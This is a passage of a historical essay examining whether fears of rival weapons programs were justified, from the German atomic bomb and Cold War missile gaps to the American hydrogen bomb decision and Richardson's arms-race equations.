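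The scale of the American program suggested that British intelligence would not have missed a German one. By 1944 it was clear that making a bomb took whole new industrial towns, which would be hard to hide from spies and bombers. Rotblat drew this conclusion soon after he reached Los Alamos that year. But it held only if Germany had to build a bomb the same way. Oppenheimer thought the Germans might find an easier way to enrich uranium, and Groves worried that they might work faster by using forced labor and ignoring safety.

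Fear also affected how people interpreted ambiguous evidence. Rotblat recalled in his Nuclear Museum interview a report of strange German constructions on the coasts of Normandy and Belgium. Some people suspected Germany was preparing to fire radioactive material at London. James Chadwick, the head of the British team, asked Rotblat to check the idea, and he calculated that the Germans couldn't make enough of it to do serious damage.

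Better intelligence might still not have changed Groves's decision, because he saw little harm in an American bomb. If the loss from our own bomb, L_U, is zero, the decision rule given earlier reduces to p > r. Building is then worthwhile whenever it makes a German first bomb even slightly less likely, whether p is 90% or 1%. The only remaining objection is the project's cost, and by 1944 the government had already committed much of the money. Someone who thought an American bomb would bring serious dangers would have needed much stronger evidence of a German program to justify continuing.

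### How large the two programs were

The table uses figures that Popp and colleagues collected.

| | Manhattan Project | German uranium program |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $2 billion | About 10 million marks |
| People | About 125,000 at the peak in mid-1944 | A small academic project |
| Uranium metal | 100,000 kg in a single reactor at Oak Ridge | About 13,700 kg produced during the whole war |
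| Heavy water | About 30,500 kg produced in North America by the end of 1945 | About 1,400 kg in the last reactor experiment |

At the 1940 exchange rate, the German budget was about $4 million, one five-hundredth of the American cost. That somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the German economy was smaller. Popp and colleagues estimate that spending 2 billion marks would have burdened Germany about as much as $2 billion burdened the United States, which makes the American effort about 200 times as large. The electricity for one uranium plant at Oak Ridge cost nearly $8 million, about twice the dollar value of the entire German budget.

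The American project also needed more people in total than it employed at its peak. About 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250. Many were construction workers who stayed only briefly.

Germany could find money for a weapon it wanted. It spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 and forced some 60,000 laborers and concentration camp prisoners to work on it, about a third of whom died. The American plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, cost about half as much as the V-2 program in comparable terms. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge cost about three times as much as Hanford, and Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have copied them in wartime, partly because Allied bombers would have found them.

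### Why Germany did not build a bomb

Heisenberg claimed after the war that he and his colleagues had quietly resisted giving Hitler a bomb. Some writers, including Thomas Powers in *Heisenberg's War*, are sympathetic to this claim, while others blame the scientists' incompetence for the lack of a bomb. The Farm Hall recordings make it hard to believe that Heisenberg knew how to build a bomb and kept the knowledge to himself, because they indicate that he had never properly calculated how much uranium one would need. But there is some evidence that he was reluctant. He helped stop a cyclotron from being moved from occupied Copenhagen to Germany, where scientists could have used this particle accelerator to make the first tiny samples of plutonium.

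The historian Mark Walker, who studied the German secret reports after they were declassified, puts more weight on the state's decisions. While Germany seemed to be winning, it had little need for a wonder weapon. Once the war turned against it, the army wanted weapons it could use soon. Walker thinks the scientists did work as hard as they could with the materials they had.

Popp and colleagues disagree sharply with that last claim. They argue that the German bomb program never began, so it couldn't have failed. Nobody in Germany produced anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no sound basis for deciding whether to spend a fortune on a bomb. The army's February 1942 report included praise for plutonium in its introduction and conclusion, but the technical part, which drew on 140 secret reports, contained no work on it. Popp and colleagues also blame the leadership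 of the Army Ordnance Office. Karl Becker, a trained chemist who had brought the uranium work under the army, killed himself in April 1940, and his successor had no ties to science.

This evidence is strong on what the scientists left undone but weaker on why, and Popp and colleagues admit that any explanation of the physicists' lack of interest is speculation. Part of the dispute is about wording, and Walker himself writes that whether the Germans tried to build a bomb depends on the meaning of "try".

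Both accounts agree that Germany never made the industrial effort that the rival premise requires. They are less certain about whether it could have. Popp and colleagues think that Germany would have had a very small chance of producing a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started an aggressive program by about mid-1940. Among other things, it lacked a theoretical paper like the one Frisch and Peierls had apparently written in a few days. The Allies could not have known in 1940 that no German physicist had written one, so their early fear was sensible even though the danger never materialized.

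The German historian Rainer Karlsch used newly available documents from Moscow to argue in *Hitlers Bombe* (2005) that German scientists had built and tested small nuclear weapons late in the war. Most historians reject this. According to Popp and colleagues, the devices he describes relied on a form of nuclear fusion that could not have worked. The Alsos mission also found no trace of even the early stages of a bomb. Some of Karlsch's documents suggest that the mission missed parts of the German work, but a few missing files would not explain the absence of the industry needed to build a bomb.

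### What happened when the premise failed

The American program did not stop or shrink when the German threat faded. Its workforce peaked in mid-1944, about when Stimson began speaking of the race in the past tense. Popp and colleagues write that the project had become so costly and complex by then that stopping it was out of the question.

The target gradually changed from Germany to Japan, a possibility officials had considered early. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that the program's emphasis would shift if they were considering using the bomb against Japan instead of Germany. The bomb was at least partly meant to deter Germany from using one that it might have. The Americans did not believe that Japan could build one, so using the bomb there meant attacking a country that could not retaliate with its own.

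The project may never have been purely defensive, since some evidence suggests that Roosevelt might have used an atomic bomb on Germany if he had had one in early 1945. But with p close to zero, the rival premise gave no reason to finish the bomb, and supporters of the project needed other reasons. The main one was that the bomb could end the war quickly and save American lives. That may have been a good reason, but it was not why the United States had started the project, and by the time people had to weigh it, the bomb was nearly ready.

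The Soviet Union was another possible rival, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. Rotblat said that in March 1944, over dinner at Chadwick's house, he heard Groves remark that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then America's allies and were doing most of the land fighting against Germany.

Rotblat's reports of the remark differ on how important this aim was to the project. In his 1985 account it was the "real purpose", though he was unsure of the exact words. In the 1989 interview it was one purpose. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history, reproduces a version in which it was the "whole purpose". Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, finds the story plausible but a little too perfect. The story is reasonable evidence that Groves was already thinking about the Soviet Union, but not that the whole program had a secret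 aim.

### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944, and histories of the project usually describe him as the only scientist to leave for moral reasons. *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) was his first public explanation of the decision. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he no longer had a reason to stay when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project.

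Groves's remark shocked Rotblat, but he stayed for another eight months. In emails that The New York Review of Books described after his death in 2005, he said he left because of the news about Germany. In a 1989 interview, he said Chadwick told him in October 1944, while OSTI puts it in November. The interviewer doubted the earlier date because the Alsos findings came later. But British intelligence had reached the same conclusion by the end of 1943, so Chadwick could have known in October.

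His personal circumstances also mattered. Rotblat warns at the start of his 1985 essay that leaving out personal elements does not make them unimportant. His wife, Tola, had stayed in Poland when the war began, and he had not heard from her for years. Chadwick suggested he give worry about her as his official reason for leaving, and Rotblat later said this was partly true. The Nazis had murdered her in the Belzec extermination camp, as the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* recounts, but he learned of her death only after he had left.

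Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that the project also pushed him out. In Wellerstein's summary of the argument, Groves was uneasy about French scientists on the project who wanted to return to Paris and see their former chief, a known Communist. This caused a row between Washington and London. Chadwick could make his life simpler by removing non-British members from the British team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Army intelligence had also compiled a file accusing Rotblat of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets, although the security chief at Los Alamos conceded that the file was worthless. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), Brown calls the departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's account but "no less noble". He adds that Chadwick saw clear advantages in having Rotblat back in Liverpool to rebuild its physics department.

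The dates offer some support for Rotblat. The French dispute surfaced in December. He says Chadwick told him about the Germans, and he asked to leave, a month or two earlier. If he remembered correctly, the dispute may better explain why Chadwick let him leave than why he wanted to. But those dates come mainly from Rotblat's recollections decades later. And according to Brown, he went on teaching nuclear physics for several years to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic program.

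Far more people stayed. Rotblat recalls in the *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, that the most common reason his colleagues gave was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the bomb would work before they debated its use. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would damage their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work. These are one man's impressions, and he had an obvious reason to contrast himself with those who stayed.

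Some of the scientists may not have known that the German threat had gone. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news so that they would keep working. When Rotblat left, security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why.

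## Other misjudged rivals, overestimated and underestimated

We cannot tell from the German bomb alone how often the rival premise is false. American officials overestimated rivals several more times over the next forty years. They also underestimated rivals, failing to notice some who had nearly finished the weapon or already had it.

### The bomber and missile gaps

In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range bombers by the end of the decade, enough to overtake the United States. Part of the evidence came from an air show near Moscow in July 1955, where the Soviets apparently flew the same few bombers past the crowd more than once. U-2 spy planes began crossing the Soviet Union a year later and found far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied. By 1960 the Soviets had fewer than 200. By then Congress had voted extra money for the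 B-52 bomber, and Boeing eventually built 744.

Fear of a missile gap soon followed. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could hit the United States from Soviet territory. That autumn the Soviets launched the first two satellites. American analysts had very little evidence of how many missiles the Soviets would build. A history by the CIA (1975) attributes the controversy to "an information gap of major proportions".

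The table compares forecasts from 1960, listed in a CIA official's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), with estimates made after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union.

| Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| Later estimate | 10–25 (September 1961) | 105–120 (October 1963) |

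Even the lowest forecast for 1961 was at least double the actual number. The September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), explains why. The first Soviet ICBM worked but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so in about 1958 Soviet leaders probably decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the world to believe there were more.

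The estimate was slow to reflect new evidence. In April 1960 a small group of analysts reported that the only operational Soviet ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam. Satellite photographs and documents from the spy Oleg Penkovsky arrived in the summer of 1961 but did not immediately change the estimate, according to Weapons and Warfare, partly because they differed so much from what analysts expected. By then John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the missile gap, won, and sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programs. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though the gap was not the only reason.

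The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought people had learned the wrong lesson from this. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he points out that the Americans overestimated the number of Soviet missiles aimed at them but greatly underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, and that after 1961 they underestimated the ICBMs too. He compared 51 long-range forecasts that secretaries of defense made between 1962 and 1971 with what the Soviets deployed. The midpoint of the forecast range was too high only twice, and for ICBMs it averaged two-thirds of the real number. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, saw no sign that the Soviets wanted a force as large as America's. Between October 1966 and October 1967, the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers rose from 340 to 720.

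Wohlstetter's figures refute the claim, common at the time, that Washington always exaggerated. They are a weaker measure of how often it erred in each direction, because his series starts just after the missile gap was discredited. Many of the 51 forecasts also cover the same years and weapons, so a single mistaken belief about Soviet intentions could make dozens of them wrong.

### The nuclear-powered bomber

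On 1 December 1958 the trade magazine Aviation Week (1958) reported that the Soviets were flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. It gave the engines' thrust and said many foreign observers had seen the aircraft. Its editorial, quoted in Time's *Armed Forces*, complained that the Soviets had "beaten us needlessly". The United States was already spending about $100 million a year on its own nuclear aircraft.

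President Eisenhower told reporters nine days later that there was no reliable evidence of any such flight. According to Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off*, the aircraft in the article closely resembled the M-50, a conventional Soviet bomber. Aviation Week's retrospective *1958* concedes that the report rested on an elaborate hoax and helped extend American funding for a few more years. Kennedy cancelled the program in 1961. It had cost about $1 billion since 1946, according to GAO's audit, *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*. At the rate Time reported, somewhat over $200 million of that came after the article, though Eisenhower would probably have spent part of it anyway.

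Soviet planners had already made a similar mistake. Between 1955 and 1957, the US Air Force carried a small reactor on a modified bomber to test radiation shielding, but the reactor never powered the aircraft. A CIA article, drawing on a later Russian account, says that Soviet intelligence took one of these flights as a step forward in an American program. The Soviets flew a reactor on their own modified bomber in the early 1960s. Neither country ever built a working nuclear-powered bomber or turned out to need one.

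### German germs and Japanese computers

Allied governments also feared that Germany would use disease as a weapon. The official American explanation, summarized in the January 1946 newspaper report *Germ Warfare*, was that information about enemy scientists secretly preparing germs had prompted defensive work that could be used for attack if necessary. British scientists tested anthrax bombs on Gruinard Island, off Scotland, in 1942 and 1943. Britain also stockpiled cattle cakes laced with anthrax, and the United States turned Camp Detrick in Maryland into a biological research center (Rickards, 2026).

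Hitler had prohibited the development of biological weapons, for reasons that are still unclear, though some Germans may have disobeyed him. The biologist Klaus Reinhardt argues from research records that an SS insect institute at Dachau did offensive work, while most historians consider its work defensive, according to National Geographic (2014). Even if Reinhardt is right, Germany had nothing close to the Allied programs, but the Allies could confirm how little it had done only after they reached its laboratories and scientists in 1945. The claim that the enemy was preparing germ weapons was mostly false of Germany but true of Japan, which had a large program and attacked Chinese cities with plague and cholera.

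A milder case is Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers suited to AI, which the country's trade ministry announced at a conference in October 1981. Western governments and companies responded with their own programs. *Project START* lists MCC in the United States, Alvey in Britain and ESPRIT in the rest of Europe. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing program, which spent about $1 billion over ten years.

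The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s without a commercial success, and by then ordinary computers had caught up with its special machines. Strategic Computing did not produce machine intelligence either. Japan made the American program easier to justify, but it was not the only cause. DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with problems in defense and recent technical advances. Cutter's *Japan's New AI Computer Project* makes Japan sound like the whole cause when it says the American government "promptly followed suit". Some American researchers were openly grateful to Japan. One paper from the 1980s, hosted by the Nautilus Institute (2012), said the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the field.

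### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report giving mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the forecast became more precise but less accurate. The agency's estimate in October 1946 was some time between 1950 and 1953, and over the next two years its analysts narrowed this toward 1953. American aircraft detected the fallout in September, but the analysts were so cut off from the detection work that they repeated the 1953 date three days before President Truman announced the test, according to the National Security Archive.

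The main mistake was about uranium. The analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and did not know about deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were already using. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium of such purity was making uranium metal, and shipping papers showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium works. The analysts calculated that the shipments could support the production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. This was far more than the estimated ore reserves allowed, but they kept the estimate of the reserves and concluded that the program was going badly.

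The CIA also underestimated China's nuclear program in 1964. In August, photographs showed a nuclear test site that would be ready in about two months. According to the Jewish Policy Center's *America's Nuclear Nightmares*, the CIA assumed that China's explosive material would come from a small plutonium reactor and would not be available until mid-1965. China tested a uranium bomb that October.

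General Groves, who in 1944 had refused to rule out a German bomb without better evidence, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build one. Truman thought they never would. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* attributes such views partly to contempt for Soviet industry. Both of Groves's positions also suited his work at the time, which was building the bomb in 1944 and guarding the American monopoly after the war.

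In 1949 the rival premise was therefore truer than American officials realized. But the United States already had more than a hundred atomic bombs, so a better estimate would have affected what it did next rather than whether it built the first one.

### Nerve gas

German chemists discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936. The encyclopedia article *Tabun (nerve agent)* puts the wartime stockpile at more than 12,000 tons. The Allies had no nerve agents and did not know that Germany had any until 1945, when advancing armies captured the factory and the weapons.

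Germany made the opposite error. Otto Ambros, the country's leading expert on chemical weapons, told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. He is said to have argued that tabun had appeared in the scientific literature in 1902, that his company had patented it in 1937, and that Allied journals had published nothing on related insecticides since 1939. In Nuremberg testimony reproduced by the Mazal Library, Ambros dated the meeting to 15 May 1943.

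The Soviet physicist Flerov had correctly guessed from Allied silence about fission that there was a secret bomb project. Ambros used similar reasoning when he wrongly inferred a secret weapon from Allied silence about insecticides. Wartime censorship covers many subjects, so a gap in the journals is weak evidence until someone rules out more ordinary explanations.

Ambros may not have believed his own argument. The chemist Frank Dinan told HistoryNet that he had searched the literature from 1896 to 1912 without finding tabun, and he suspects Ambros misled Hitler on purpose. Whatever Ambros intended, fear of retaliation was probably one reason Germany never used the gas, so overestimating a rival does not always make a government more aggressive. The Allies underestimated Germany without being harmed by it here, but that was mostly luck, since they had no nerve agents to retaliate with.

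### Why the estimates went wrong

Officials often assumed that a rival would do what they would do, which led them to overestimate some rivals and underestimate others. In 1942 Arthur Compton feared a German bomb largely because of the progress the Americans had made. After the war, CIA analysts expected the Soviets to take about as long to build a bomb as the Americans had, although the Soviets already knew that one could work. In the 1960s many Americans believed that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed the Soviets thought so too.

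Secrecy allowed these assumptions, but more information did not always correct them. The calcium reports were detailed and timely, but the forecast stayed the same because the analysts judged the reports against a less well-supported figure that they trusted more.

The two errors also do unequal harm. CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes analysts who leaned toward the worst plausible case because an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". This caution makes sense when deciding whether to prepare. If missing a real rival does nine times as much harm as preparing for an imaginary one, a government should prepare whenever the chance of a real rival is above 10%. But the caution should not go into the estimate as well, because it then gets counted twice. An analyst who privately thinks the chance is 5% may report 15% to be safe, and a minister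 who applies the 10% rule will then prepare, though neither would have done so at 5%. The reasoning also assumes that over-insurance is harmless, which is false if the insurance is itself dangerous or the rival reacts to it.

Some estimates helped the people who made them. The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest forecasts of Soviet missiles. It still claimed about 50 launchers in September 1961, when everyone else had settled on 10 to 25. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest forecasts. Theirs were closer to the truth, but self-interest may have influenced them as well.

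Analysts can err without any such motive. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they share the general public's biases in judging uncertainty. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance, though improvement on a test may not carry over to a real crisis.

### How often the rival premise has been right

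The cases in this section can't show how often rivals are misjudged, because people remember them for being striking. If a government correctly judges that its neighbor is ten years from a weapon, nobody holds an inquiry. Counting famous failures leaves out these correct judgments.

Researchers have systematically counted errors in estimates of nuclear weapons programs, but their results conflict. The political scientist Alexander Bollfrass wrote in Good Authority that American and British estimates of other countries' nuclear programs were right well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper by Montgomery and Mount, examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States overestimated their programs much more often than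 it underestimated them or judged them correctly.

The two papers may conflict partly because they counted different things. If an agency correctly reports for nine years that a country has no bomb, and then gets the date of the first test wrong, it scores 90% if you count reports and zero if you count countries. This difference in counting can't easily explain why the papers disagree about the direction of the errors. I don't think either result is solid enough to use as a base rate.

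Bollfrass's later article, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina and found that analysts habitually exaggerated only when they expected an arms race. This bears more directly on the argument, because people who say that a rival will build the technology anyway are nearly always expecting an arms race. But the evidence for the finding comes almost entirely from India, and even there the same expectation sometimes led analysts to underestimate. They watched China so closely for anything that might prompt India to build a bomb that they missed the preparations for India's first nuclear explosion in 1974.

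### What would show that a rival is close

The most useful evidence that a rival is building a technology is something it must do to build it and would have no other reason to do. The calcium shipments met this test. Hiring good scientists, owning raw materials and publishing less don't meet it, because countries also do these things for other reasons.

Analysts still have to decide how much it means to find nothing, as Groves did with Germany. The September 1961 missile estimate handled this unusually well. It said the United States had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and explained that the top of its range allowed for sites nobody had found. A search of half the territory has an even chance of missing any one site, but it would miss all of seven scattered sites less than 1% of the time. A search that finds nothing is therefore much stronger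 evidence against a large program than against a small one.

A rival's abilities are also easier to judge than its intentions. Bollfrass found that analysts usually described a country's existing nuclear facilities accurately but had far more trouble predicting what it would do with them, and that more intelligence about its intentions did not reliably help. International inspections did help, even when inspectors checked only declared sites. A rival's boasts are less reliable. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile capabilities, while Pakistan and North Korea were open about wanting nuclear weapons and still got them sooner than American intelligence expected.

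## How building a weapon can provoke the rival's programme

An accurate estimate of a rival's programme can still mislead, because the rival may be building in response to us. The independence premise assumes that it is not, and critics of the Cold War arms race thought that assumption plainly false. Records opened since then partly support the critics.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state may then arm too, which leaves the first no safer than before, even if neither wanted a war. Robert Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that the severity of the problem depends on two variables.

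One variable is whether offense or defense has the advantage. If attacking is easier than defending, a state can feel safe only by being stronger than its neighbor, and two neighbors can't both be stronger. The other is whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A fortress can only defend, but a tank division can defend a border or invade across it. Together the two variables produce four situations.

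| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Arms look alike | Very dangerous: defensive preparations look like plans to attack | A dilemma, but both states can often be secure |
| Arms can be told apart | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; a build-up gives warning | Very stable: states can defend themselves without alarming anyone |

Nuclear bombs belong near the top left. A government can use the same bomb to retaliate or to launch a surprise attack, so it can't point to what it has built as proof that it only wants to deter attacks.

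### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, described arms races with two equations. Let x be our level of arms and y the rival's. Each changes over time as follows:

dx/dt = k × y − a × x + g

dy/dt = l × x − b × y + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which each side's arms grow. The terms k × y and l × x are reactions to the other side's arms, so a large k means that we respond strongly to the rival's. The terms a × x and b × y represent the cost and fatigue that slow each side's growth, and they increase with the size of its arsenal. The constants g and h cover everything that would make each side arm even if the other had no arms, such as ambition, old grievances or other enemies.

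If k and l are 0.5, a and b are 1, and g and h are 10, both sides level off at 20, because 0.5 × 20 − 20 + 10 = 0. If k and l are instead 1.5 and both sides start at 20, each side's arms at first grow at a rate of 1.5 × 20 − 20 + 10 = 20 a year, and the rate rises as they grow. Each side has about 46 after one year and about 159 after three. In general, arms level off if a × b is greater than k × l and grow without limit if it is smaller.

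We can also use the equations to work out how much of the rival's arsenal is a reaction to ours. If we hold our arsenal fixed at x, the rival settles at (l × x + h) / b. In the stable example, the rival settles at 20 if we have 20 and at 10 if we have none, so half of its arsenal of 20 is a reaction to ours. In the runaway example, we could end the spiral on our own by staying at 20, but the rival would settle at 40, twice our level. A government that fears being outnumbered might refuse to stop at 20 even if it accepted that it was provoking its rival.

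Richardson thought of his equations as describing what would happen if people didn't stop to think. The equations also deal with amounts, whereas the decision to invent a new weapon is closer to a yes-or-no choice.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb, which American officials called the Super, uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion. Its makers can always add more fusion fuel, so its power has no built-in limit. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and his allies in Washington pressed for a crash program to build one. Herbert York, who later ran one of the two American weapons laboratories, summarizes their case in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975). They said that the Soviets were bound to build the bomb eventually, so forgoing it would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

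The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers about a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. Eight of its nine members attended, and none would endorse the program, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They wanted more atomic bombs, new ones for the battlefield, and tests of "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little fusion. They objected only to the Super, and said they were reluctant to see the United States "take the initiative in precipitating this development".

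The members disagreed about whether American restraint should have conditions. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, argued in a majority annex that the United States should never produce the bomb. To the argument that the Soviets would build one anyway, they replied that the Soviets might well not have one within a decade, that an American program would not deter them, and that if they ever used one, American atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They also hoped that refusing would set an example.

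In their minority annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint to inviting other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors, which mattered because the committee had concluded that only a full test could show whether a design worked.

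Both annexes held that the existing stockpile would protect the country if the Soviets went ahead, so neither relied on Soviet goodwill. This argument challenges the no-alternative premise. But their advice also depended partly on the poor state of the technology. At his security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer said he could not imagine the report having the same tone if the committee had known in 1949 what it knew by early 1951, when Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a workable design. He also testified, in an exchange that Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces, that the committee's opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent", although his annex had said "never".

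Most of the commissioners agreed with their advisers, but President Truman did not. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the bomb would continue.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| June 1948 | | Government orders a feasibility study |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman announces his decision | |
| 26 February 1950 | | Government orders development of a bomb |
| 1 November 1952 | "Mike" test: 10 megatons, with liquid fuel | |
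| 12 August 1953 | | "Layer Cake" test: 0.4 megatons, partly from fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | "Bravo" test: 15 megatons, in a form suited to aircraft | |
| 22 November 1955 | | First true Soviet superbomb: a few megatons |

York dates the last test to 23 November. The 1953 Soviet device was not a superbomb, because its design could not be scaled up indefinitely. It was slightly less powerful than the largest American atomic bomb, which used no fusion and yielded half a megaton in November 1952.

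### What the Soviets were already doing

*Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (Goncharov, 1996), written by a physicist who worked on the Soviet Union's 1955 bomb, is the best account of the Soviet side. Goncharov writes that spy reports in 1945 first prompted Soviet officials to look into a superbomb. A small team began theoretical work in June 1946. In March 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed description of an American design, which Soviet leaders took as evidence that the United States might be about to make major advances. They ordered a feasibility study three months later.

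The Soviet government was responding to an American program that it had overestimated. Work on the Super had low priority in 1948 and had produced nothing practical. The Allies had made a similar mistake when they responded to the German atomic bomb program.

That autumn Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist on one of the new teams, thought of the Layer Cake, a design that alternated layers of uranium and fusion fuel. By June 1949 Soviet scientists had drawn up recommendations for further work. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the nuclear program, made no new decisions about them until the day of Truman's announcement. A special committee took up the subject within four days, and the government ordered the bomb's development on 26 February. In his companion article, *The Race Accelerates*, Goncharov writes that the government did so "only after" Truman's directive.

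American tests also spurred the program. A month after Mike, Beria told his scientists to "marshal every effort" to finish the Layer Cake. They concluded from news of Bravo that a much better design existed, and found its central principle within about two months.

Truman's critics can therefore point to an American stimulus before nearly every important Soviet step. His defenders can reply that Soviet teams had been studying the hydrogen bomb for more than three years before his decision, and that Sakharov's design was his own. Soviet scientists had also begun looking for a more powerful two-stage bomb in 1952, before the American Mike test. Beria had another reason to wait in 1949, since the atomic bomb was the top Soviet priority until its test that August, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*.

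A government can order a detailed program in under four weeks only if its scientists have done most of the planning. Truman's announcement probably had more effect on when the Soviets began full development than on whether they did. The early reports from spies also complicate his critics' case, because they show that secret American research alarmed the Soviets before any public decision to build, and the General Advisory Committee wanted some of that research to continue.

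### What waiting would have cost

York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had ignored his example. He assumed that the United States would still have improved its atomic bombs and that the Soviets would still have tested the Layer Cake in August 1953.

In what York calls the "worst plausible" case, the Soviets also test a true superbomb in November 1955, as they really did. The United States detects the Soviets' 1953 test and starts a crash program of its own. If the program takes as long as the real one did, an American superbomb follows in about April 1956, five months after the Soviet one. York thinks it could have come as early as September 1955, because by 1953 the Americans would have had faster computers and results from boosted bombs. Neither side could have gained much from a few months' lead, since building a large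 number of weapons takes years and the United States had more factories.

York thinks a longer Soviet delay is more likely. Without the Mike test, Soviet scientists would have had less reason to suspect that a much better design existed, and he estimates that they would have had a superbomb in 1957 or 1958, well after the Americans. He also sees a chance, well below 50 percent, that the delay would have allowed Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev to agree to do without the weapon.

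The Soviet records, which opened long after York wrote in 1975, mostly support his argument. He believed that both countries had started high-priority programs at about the same time. If the Soviets were waiting for Truman's decision, even the Layer Cake might have come later than York assumed. But he also relies on hindsight. In January 1950 nobody in Washington knew that the Soviets would test an intermediate device first, giving more than two years' warning of a true hydrogen bomb. York also assumes that a president who had publicly renounced the bomb would reverse himself at once, and that the scientists would then succeed on schedule. His reconstruction shows that waiting would probably have been safe, but not that Truman could have known it.

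### Whether the Soviets would have believed it

Sakharov defended Truman's side of the argument. In his memoirs, quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he says that Soviet leaders would have taken any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, as either a "clever feint" or stupidity, and would have pressed ahead either way, to avoid the trap or to exploit the mistake.

Sakharov's account deserves attention because he knew the programme from the inside and later became one of the Soviet government's best-known critics. But in 1949 he was a junior physicist who had visited the weapons laboratory only once, and his account describes what Stalin and Beria would have thought. His own motives may also have differed from theirs. In *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, from the American Institute of Physics, he recalls an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable", a feeling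 many Americans had about their own work.

There is good reason to think he was right about how the leaders would have read an American refusal. Evan Montgomery argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) that a state can reveal peaceful motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive arms are distinguishable and neither offense nor defense has the advantage. Neither condition held for the hydrogen bomb. The committee also wanted the United States to announce restraint while making more atomic bombs, though it already had far more than the Soviets, so a suspicious government would have learned little from the announcement.

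Still, Sakharov's claim is compatible with the dates in the Soviet records. A government that distrusts a renunciation can keep its scientists at work but move more slowly because it sees no rival bomb to match. In the months before Truman spoke, Beria had not approved the scientists' plans, even though the United States had renounced nothing. The Fermi and Rabi proposal would also have been harder to dismiss than a bare promise, because each side could have watched for the other's tests.

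### Missile defense and multiple warheads

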